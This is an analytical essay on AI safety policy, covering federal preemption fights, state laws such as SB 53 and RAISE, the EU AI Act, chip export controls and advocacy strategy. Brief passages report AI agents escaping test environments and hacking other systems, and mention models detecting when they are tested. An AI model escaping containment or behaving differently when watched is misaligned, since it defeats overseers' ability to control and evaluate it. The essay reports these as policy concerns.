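Companies that lose a fight over a state law can ask Congress for preemption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject. The industry mainly argues that dozens of different state laws are expensive to follow. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), most of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

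The industry has lost several of these fights. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

President Trump also tried to discourage state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws.

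The clearest rollback was in Colorado, whose 2024 AI Act aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. The original law was stricter than SB 53 in some ways, but it also applied to many more companies, so Colorado's decision to replace it does not show that strictness alone made it vulnerable.

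In June 2026 a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives proposed a draft national AI law. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and fined them up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have required outside audits twice a year, which neither California nor New York does. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, and replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with national rules.

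Reactions to the draft federal AI bill did not depend on how strict it was. Shaw (2026) reports in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, praised the draft and looked forward to "preemptive federal AI legislation". Safety campaigners attacked it, and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake". Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) says House Democrats rejected it within hours, although three Democrats had helped release it. The trade group was apparently willing to accept audits to get rid of state laws, much as chemical companies in the 1980s wanted one national labelling rule.

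The trade group's charitable arm flew a dozen congressional staff to Texas to meet technology executives, and they returned four days before the draft bill came out. The trip shows that the group had access to staff, but the bill was long, so it was probably almost finished by then.

The sponsors introduced a narrower bill in July. In November one of them, Lori Trahan, said it would become a "floor", which would let states keep any law more protective than the national one.

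A Senate draft went further than the House's. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of unsafe models. Companies could challenge these decisions in court. The draft would also override state laws, and negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators were split over how far to go. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. This may strengthen those who want a minimum standard.

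### Do light laws meet less opposition?

In California, the lighter bill, SB 53, drew much less opposition than SB 1047. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* describes "ferocious pushback" against SB 1047 involving 165 companies and organisations. For SB 53, the Assembly committee listed five groups opposed and four more that would oppose it unless it was amended, none of them frontier developers. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of activity, and some groups had not had time to respond to the latest changes, but the difference is large.

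Even SB 53, a disclosure law, met resistance. In a joint letter, CCIA and two other trade groups called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before any penalty. They also objected to requiring confidential reports on models that companies use only internally.

The campaign for preemption began before states had passed strict laws. When Congress considered the ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, no state had a law aimed at catastrophic AI risks, as Salib pointed out at the time. SB 1047 may have alarmed companies even though it failed, and some commentators who criticised it in 2024 had called for preemption. But a ban on state AI laws would have blocked the milder SB 53 as well as SB 1047. A state that passes a mild law to avoid provoking the industry may therefore still lose that law to preemption.

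Election spending is harder to connect to how strict a law is. Leading the Future, a political group that supports the AI industry, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. That December it ran advertisements against Bores's campaign for Congress, claiming that RAISE would "fail to keep people safe" and "crush jobs". They appeared the same week Hochul replaced the strict text with a milder one, so the change did not protect the law's sponsor from attack. The group may have meant the advertisements partly as a warning to other legislators.

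The industry is also not united in opposing regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

### Europe's stricter law and the milder Paris Call

The European Union's AI Act is stricter on frontier developers than SB 53, yet most leading American developers have agreed to follow its code of practice. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet the Act's legal duties. The code's safety chapter calls for risk assessments, protection against theft and, in many cases, outside evaluation of the most capable models.

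Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has to comply with the Act and, like any company that doesn't sign, show in some other way that it does.

The Act's penalties help explain why so many signed. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, The Next Web, August 2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million, hundreds of times the maximum for a violation of SB 53.

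Other parts of the Act have been harder to keep on schedule. Its rules for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That November the Commission proposed delaying the rules until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. It said the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

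The missing standards were a real obstacle, but the Commission also wanted to reduce the burden on European business. Its proposal kept the main duties of frontier developers, which fall on a few companies that had mostly accepted the code. The high-risk rules, by contrast, would affect thousands of firms in many industries. American regulators had a similar experience when their ergonomics rule covered almost every workplace. The European delay is better evidence about broad, unfinished rules than about strict rules for frontier models.

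The Paris Call of November 2026 is much less demanding. Its signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026). It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

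Google therefore signed the more demanding European code but not the milder Paris Call. Signing the code makes it easier to comply with a law that carries large fines, whereas staying out of the Paris Call has no obvious downside. Google may have had other reasons, but its choices don't fit the idea that asking for less is enough to get companies to sign.

### Keeping models inside the company

Some safety laws apply mainly when a company releases a model, which may encourage companies to use their most powerful models only internally. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it makes a new model available to others. If it uses the model only internally, it must send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months. An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal assessments public. New York's law follows the same pattern.

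It is well documented that AI companies have powerful unreleased models. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The employees said they were concerned that the models were unsafe. Axios did not report that anyone wanted to avoid a disclosure law.

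So the avoidance is still only a fear. It would be serious if it happened, because a model kept internal could still escape control or be stolen, even though strangers couldn't misuse it. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal did not make it safe. The confidential reports give state officials some information about these risks, but outside researchers cannot check the reports.

Europe's AI Act may leave a larger gap, because it generally exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. By October 2026 the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contained their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, The Next Web (October 2026) reported that some lawyers argue the exemption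 puts such testing beyond the Act's reach. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, said the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Those cases may settle how far the exemption goes, but no court has yet accepted the lawyers' argument.

### Chips designed to fit the limits

The best-measured example of avoidance in AI is the response to US limits on exporting advanced chips to China. Their purpose is to protect national security, and they bind chip sellers more than AI developers. But the limits are numerical, so it is possible to see exactly how a company responded.

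The first version, in October 2022, restricted a chip only if it was both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's leading chip, the H100, exceeded both limits. Nvidia made the H800 for Chinese customers. It was about as fast at most AI calculations but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which it released in December 2024.

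A year after the first rule, the government removed the data-exchange test, which brought the H800 under the restrictions. The new rule relied on a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation, and on a measure of how densely that performance is packed into the chip. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368, just below one of the new thresholds, 2,400.

The H20 avoided the rule, but Nvidia had to give up far more performance than before. The chip calculated only about 15 percent as fast as the H100. It ran finished models much better than that figure suggests because it could read its memory quickly, but the tighter rule made a large difference for training new models.

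Smuggling is harder to measure. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. American prosecutors have filed several cases, including one in 2025 over an alleged scheme to export at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips.

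By a rough calculation, smuggling may have nearly doubled the computing speed that China gained from legal H20 sales. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to sell more than a million H20s in China in 2024, for about $12 billion. A million H20s have the computing speed of about 150,000 H100s. If all 140,000 smuggled chips were as fast as an H100, they raised the total to the equivalent of about 290,000 H100s. Under the older, milder rule, the same $12 billion could have bought about 400,000 H800s at $30,000 each.

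On these figures, the stricter rule reduced China's supply despite avoidance and evasion. But smuggling near the top of the estimated range could have cancelled the reduction, though some smuggling would probably have happened under the milder rule too. The calculation also leaves out Chinese-made chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the controls help Chinese competitors by protecting their market. That is plausible, but China was already trying to build its own chip industry before the controls, and Nvidia would gain from any loosening of them.

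The government later loosened the controls. In December 2025 President Trump said the United States would let Nvidia sell the H200 chip to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100 and more than six times as fast as the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fit the limits.

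## How ambitious should AI safety demands be?

California and New York mainly require frontier developers to disclose what they are doing about risk. In 2026 two groups asked the US government to go further, one much further than the other.

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask for a pause, and they argued that no company or country could slow down alone (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

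Eight weeks later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban artificial superintelligence permanently. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that their bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also includes a "corporate death penalty" and a policy of seeking similar bans abroad.

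Both are still only demands, so no company has yet had to obey, evade or escape either one. Advocates have to judge how likely a demand is to become a requirement, how much safety it would then bring, and how asking for it affects their chances of getting everything else they want.

### The case for each approach

In 2023 some AI safety advocates described a trade-off between how useful a proposal is and how feasible it is. They compared two standards. Under the first, outsiders audit a company every quarter, and it may not start a large training run without strong evidence that the run is safe. Under the second, the company audits itself and reports anything it considers dangerous. Companies will accept self-auditing much more readily, but it protects the public less.

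Asking for what companies can achieve now has benefits beyond a better chance of success. A government cannot halt dangerous training until it knows who is able to do it, so modest reporting rules may be a necessary first step. Published test results and protection for whistleblowers make officials more likely to hear about alarming behaviour while they can still act. Staff may also work harder towards a goal they think they can reach, as Karnofsky argued about Anthropic's policy. The trade-off does not always apply, because some measures, such as better protection against theft, also serve a company's own interests.

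Other advocates ask for what they think safety requires, including a halt to AI development. If the main danger is a system that humans cannot control, a published framework will not contain it, and tests may miss the danger if the model can detect that it is being tested. On this view, advocates should spend most of their limited time on rules that would be enough. These advocates also worry that weak standards crowd out strong ones. A company that has signed a mild standard can say it has done its part, and the pressure on it fades. If several organisations write competing standards, companies can pick the easiest.

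People who support a halt can also support milder laws. Some who want a ban welcomed SB 53 and RAISE, reasoning that they give up little by publicly endorsing a bill when no stronger one is competing for the same votes. They would still rather campaign for strong rules themselves. The risk is a muddled message, since listeners may wonder why someone who wants a worldwide halt is praising a disclosure law.

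A third option is to ask for strict rules that take effect in stages, or only once a set condition is met. "Pacing the Frontier" comes close to this. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, attributes its wide support partly to its distinction between preparing to intervene and intervening now. People could sign it while disagreeing about whether the danger had arrived, or even what the danger was. The approach also suits companies that are afraid to slow down alone, a fear that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes as common among them.

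But an executive could sign "Pacing the Frontier" without changing anything, because it asks for the ability to slow down without specifying when anyone must do it. A conditional law would have to specify when and who judges whether that point has been reached. Anthropic's experience suggests that the company that would have to stop should not be the judge.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a modest rule would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 20 percent if every company obeyed it. It has a 60 percent chance of adoption, and compliance would be 90 percent. Its expected cut is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 10.8 percent. A demanding rule would cut the risk by 80 percent if every company obeyed it, but has a 10 percent chance of adoption, and compliance would be 50 percent. Its expected cut is 4 percent. The demanding rule would need a 27 percent chance of adoption to match the modest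 one.

If advocates ask for the demanding rule and lose, however, they may still be able to win the modest one, which cuts the risk by 18 percent once in force. Asking for the demanding rule first is better than asking only for the modest one if the chance of winning the modest rule after a loss is above about 42 percent. The first attempt would therefore be worth making even if its failure lowered that chance from 60 to 43 percent.

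Advocates who start small can also try again by asking for the demanding rule later. The order matters only if the first demand changes the second's chances. Otherwise, both orders would produce the same expected cut of 13.7 percent.

| Order | What the first demand does to the second | Expected cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Either | Nothing | 13.7% |
| Demanding rule first | Its failure halves the modest rule's chance, to 30% | 8.9% |
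| Demanding rule first | Its failure raises the modest rule's chance to 75% | 16.2% |
| Modest rule first | Its adoption ends any chance of the demanding rule | 12.4% |
| Modest rule first | Its adoption doubles the demanding rule's chance, to 20% | 15.0% |

With these numbers, crowding out does limited damage because the demanding rule was unlikely to pass anyway. It would matter more if that rule had started with a better chance. A backlash that also defeats the modest rule does much more damage than crowding out. The table also leaves out delay. A failed campaign might mean a year with no rule in force, which is serious if the danger is growing quickly.

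Persistence also changes the comparison. Suppose advocates choose one rule and propose it every year until it passes, with the same chance of passing each time. After three years, the modest rule has a 94 percent chance of being law and the demanding one has 27 percent, so the modest rule is well ahead. After six years, the demanding rule has a 47 percent chance of having passed and an expected cut of 18.7 percent, slightly more than the modest rule's 17.9 percent. However, a bill that has failed five times may not have the same chance on the sixth attempt.

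A rule that imposes the demanding requirements only after a defined warning sign could do better than either the modest rule or the unconditional demanding one. It might have a 40 percent chance of adoption, because legislators know it may never take effect, and compliance might be 70 percent, because companies know that their competitors must stop too. It would then match the modest rule if the warning sign had a 48 percent chance of appearing and being recognised before a catastrophe. Advocates who expect a clear warning should therefore like this kind of rule much more than those who expect none.

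These calculations hold only if every reduction in risk is worth having. If a single company that builds an uncontrollable system is enough to cause disaster, only large reductions in risk prevent it, and the modest rule is worth nothing, however likely it is to pass. The demanding rule would also achieve nothing if half the companies ignored it, so it has value only if its 50 percent compliance means an even chance that all of them obey. Two people who agree about politics could therefore make opposite demands because they disagree about whether small reductions are worth having.

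### Do large demands help smaller ones?

Psychologists have studied a small-scale version of this question since the 1970s. According to SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Robert Cialdini's team ran the original experiment by asking 72 students at Arizona State University to take some young delinquents on a two-hour trip to the zoo. Students who had first turned down a much larger request, to volunteer at a detention centre two days a week for two years, agreed to the zoo trip much more often than the others. Cialdini thought this was because people feel they should return a concession. Other researchers repeated the experiment with 410 people in Cologne 45 years later and got almost the same result.

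The door-in-the-face effect is small on average. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (Feeley, Anker and Aloe, 2012) combined 35 years of experiments. In 78 comparisons of whether people said yes, the correlation was 0.126, roughly equivalent to raising agreement from 44 to 56 percent. In 39 comparisons of whether people did what they were asked, it was 0.052, too small to distinguish from no effect. An older review, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), found that the technique worked only if the smaller request followed quickly.

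Opening with an extreme request can also backfire. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin (2013) found that after refusing an extreme request, people who were thinking abstractly were less likely than concrete thinkers to agree to a small one. Both groups usually agreed when asked only for the small favour. A legislator considering a catastrophe that has never happened may well be thinking abstractly, though nobody has tested the technique on such legislators.

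In politics, one group often makes the large demand and another makes the small one. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 people to test whether a radical flank helps or harms its moderate allies.

In the experiment on animal rights, participants read about a group that wanted either to improve factory farms or to end all use of animals for food. Its members either marched peacefully or used radical tactics, such as blocking traffic and throwing blood on delivery trucks. All participants then read the same description of a second, moderate group. Average support for the moderate group was 5.25 when the first group used radical tactics and 5.01 when it marched peacefully. A radical goal made no significant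 difference to that support.

The climate experiment had a similar result. Support for a moderate group rose by about a seventh of a standard deviation when another group had damaged property and thrown stones. Support did not change significantly when the other group wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year, rather than phase it out in cars and buildings over 15 years.

These results give little reason to think that a radical goal, such as halting AI development, makes milder demands look reasonable, but they don't show that it harms those demands either. The group making the radical demand may lose support, though. In the animal-rights experiment, a group's goal of ending all use of animals for food reduced support for that group from 4.46 to 2.53. Giving up meat would change most people's daily lives, so a group calling for a ban on superintelligence might not lose as much support.

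Simpson and colleagues note that their design may have favoured the moderates, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession and could easily contrast them. Outside the laboratory, opponents can also try to convince the public that the moderates and radicals are the same people.

None of this is strong evidence about legislation. Students deciding whether to volunteer don't have to consider lobbyists, a party or an election, as legislators do. In the zoo experiment, the same person made both requests, so the smaller one was a concession that students could return. A senator who rejects one group's ban has received no concession if a different group proposes a disclosure bill a year later. The path from SB 1047 to SB 53 is more relevant, but it is a single case, and a year is a long gap for an effect that depends on the second request following quickly.

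### Do modest rules lead to stricter ones?

Asking for a small favour first can also make people more willing to do a larger one, perhaps because they come to see themselves as helpful. The evidence for this is no better than for starting with a large request. In 1983 Beaman and colleagues reviewed fifteen years of experiments and found mixed results, including some in which asking for the small favour first made people less willing. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* found an average correlation of 0.17 under the best conditions, close to the 0.15 it found for starting large. The effect of starting small did not depend on how soon the second request came, whereas the effect of starting large did, so starting small is slightly more relevant to laws passed years apart.

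The opposite worry is that modest measures satisfy people. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* through experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Companies' modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

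A later study, *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023), found much less crowding out when it tested real company pledges on more than 2,800 Americans. Coca-Cola's promises about plastic waste had no significant effect on support for a law requiring bottle deposits. Walmart's efforts to protect bees from insecticides raised support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100. Participants who read about these efforts were more likely to think the problem was already being solved, a belief associated with less support for regulation. But they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the rules, which was associated with more support.

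Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier experiment on industry-wide efforts. They found no effect in the full sample and a drop of less than two points among participants who passed a check on whether they had taken in the information. Their studies covered only the general public, so the results don't rule out the effect that Malhotra and colleagues found among activists and officials, who have more say in what a law contains.

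Most leading AI developers have voluntarily adopted frontier safety frameworks, so these frameworks resemble the case in which crowding out was strongest. Yet they did not prevent California and New York from later passing laws that made such frameworks compulsory. They may still have influenced the kind of regulation legislators chose.

Climate policy offers evidence from actual laws. Many economists favour a carbon price, which charges polluters for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, but governments often struggle to introduce one. *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* sets out a theory, with examples from Germany and California, that adopting less efficient policies first prepares the way for stricter ones. For instance, a subsidy for solar panels might create companies that later support a carbon price.

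*Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) found this pattern consistently in the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. A working-paper version, *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (2022), reports that countries with more climate policies already in place later adopted higher carbon prices. But that analysis included only countries that eventually priced carbon, so it leaves out any where early policies were not followed by a carbon price. Countries that cared more about the climate may also have done more at every stage, without one policy causing the next.

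A mild version of a strict policy can also fail to lead to the strict one. *Sequencing, spending, and symbolism* (Lilliestam et al., 2025) found that low carbon taxes mostly served to raise money or pay for tax reforms rather than to cut emissions. But some countries set a low tax at first to avoid opposition, and designed it to rise once taxpayers had had time to adapt.

For AI, this suggests that advocates who accept a modest law should try to get the next step written into it. Otherwise, they will have to win the whole argument again to strengthen it. The Montreal Protocol's members tightened their limits on CFCs within the same treaty. New York's RAISE Act allows for this in a small way, by letting its new office add reporting requirements without returning to the legislature.

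### When a weak rule is worse than none

The model by Laufer and colleagues shows that accepting whatever rule is on offer can also reduce safety. In the simple version described earlier, each firm earned 1 for every unit of total safety and paid the square of the amount it added. A rule that bound only the specialist firm let the developer stop contributing, and total safety fell from 1.0 to 0.8.

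The same numbers can also show how a stronger rule might benefit both firms.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Finished product must reach 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Developer must add 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Developer must add 1 and product must reach 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

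Without a rule, each firm stops at 0.5 because it pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue it brings in. Both would earn more if each added 1. But if the developer added 1 first, the specialist would still do best by adding only 0.5, and the developer's profit would fall to 0.5. A promise from the specialist to do more would not help, because it could gain by breaking it. If both face requirements, each can invest knowing that the other has to do its share, so safety doubles and both profits rise by a third.

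Requirements can still be too strict. In this example, if the finished product had to exceed 4, at least one firm would lose money, so the firms would not make it.

Laufer and colleagues use a fuller model in which firms invest in performance as well as safety. They prove that, when costs rise with the square of effort and each firm would invest in both without regulation, there is always some weak rule on the specialist alone that reduces safety. Letting the firms renegotiate how they share revenue did not prevent this in their simulations. A rule on the developer alone never had this effect.

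A "weak" rule here is one that requires no more safety than the market would have provided without it. Only weak rules backfire in this model, and in the simple version only requirements between 0.75 and 1.0 do. A rule that requires slightly more than companies already do would not count as weak, and neither would SB 53, whose main duties fall on the largest developers. The danger is a compromise that drops the duties on developers and keeps a mild rule for the hospitals, banks and software firms that use the developers' models.

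The model also leaves out most of what makes strict rules backfire elsewhere. It assumes that customers can see how safe a product is and will pay for safety, that penalties always work, and that the developer has no competitors. A real developer whose rivals aren't covered by the rule might lose business under a high standard rather than gain from it, and much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who never bought the product. The model is more useful to advocates for choosing which companies a rule should cover than for setting exactly how much to demand of them.

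### Would demanding rules lose a race?

Opponents of strict rules often argue that such rules would let another country win the race to build advanced AI. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that dropping safety rules to win the race makes sense only if the lead lasts, regulation slows innovation substantially, and a country without safeguards ends up more secure. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are false.

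Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Because software spreads quickly, a country that drops safeguards to move faster may still face the danger long after it has lost its lead. Abiri also cites research which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. Clear rules can also reassure investors worried about uncertain liability.

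The security argument covers three periods. In the near term, Abiri expects the main harms to come from cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation, which are easier for an adversary to carry out if developers have no duty to prevent misuse. In the medium term, AI could help small groups make biological weapons. In the long term, countries racing each other might deploy systems that none of them can control. If every country drops its rules because the others might drop theirs, all of them become less safe.

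The claim about the lead is the weakest part of this argument. A small gap between released models is weak evidence about the models companies keep to themselves. If AI takes over most of the work of AI research, a lead of a few months might grow instead of disappearing. The evidence on innovation comes largely from environmental regulation, and a rule that requires filters on a factory is very different from one that forbids a company to train its next model.

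Rapid imitation also weakens the case for one country halting alone. If competitors can catch up within months, a country gains little by racing, but one that stopped would soon fall behind, and others would still build the dangerous systems. Abiri's case is therefore strongest for safeguards that barely slow development, such as testing and security, and for strict limits that rivals adopt together. Sanders and Casar's bill partly addresses this by making an international ban official US policy, but its domestic ban would take effect even if other countries had not adopted one.

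### Can a demand change what is politically possible?

The invented example treats the demanding rule's 10 percent chance of adoption as fixed, but advocates can influence it. If their campaign raised it to 27 percent, the demanding rule would match the modest one even without a fallback. A proposal that seems hopeless can also give supporters something to organise around and make politicians explain why they oppose it.

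Opinion shifted in 2026. In July, Axios wrote that momentum for a pause, or some other way of controlling the pace, had reached a "historic tipping point", and reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the need to slow down. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that by September both industry and government figures were calling for a pause in the most advanced AI development. Cappelletti reports that a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and an engineer at Google DeepMind publicly supported the ban.

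It is less clear that demands caused the shift. Axios credits a summer of unsettling advances in AI capabilities. People had been calling for a pause for years, and those calls may have made others more receptive, but the timing suggests that events mattered more. OSHA's vinyl chloride limit also came soon after news of workers' deaths.

The ban is still unlikely to pass. Cappelletti notes that the Republican-controlled Congress was struggling to agree on much milder AI rules and that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. Even if Congress passed the bill, Trump could veto it. Safety demands can also turn opinion against regulation. SB 1047, for instance, may have strengthened the campaign for preemption.

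If political will depends mostly on events, an ambitious demand may be useful mainly because it is ready when one happens. Legislators in a hurry tend to use a text that already exists, so its details matter even while it has no chance of passing. Sanders and Casar's bill needs a more precise definition of superintelligence. The current one includes any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Companies could argue for years about whether models already on sale meet that description, and a regulator would need a test that settles the question before a company starts training.
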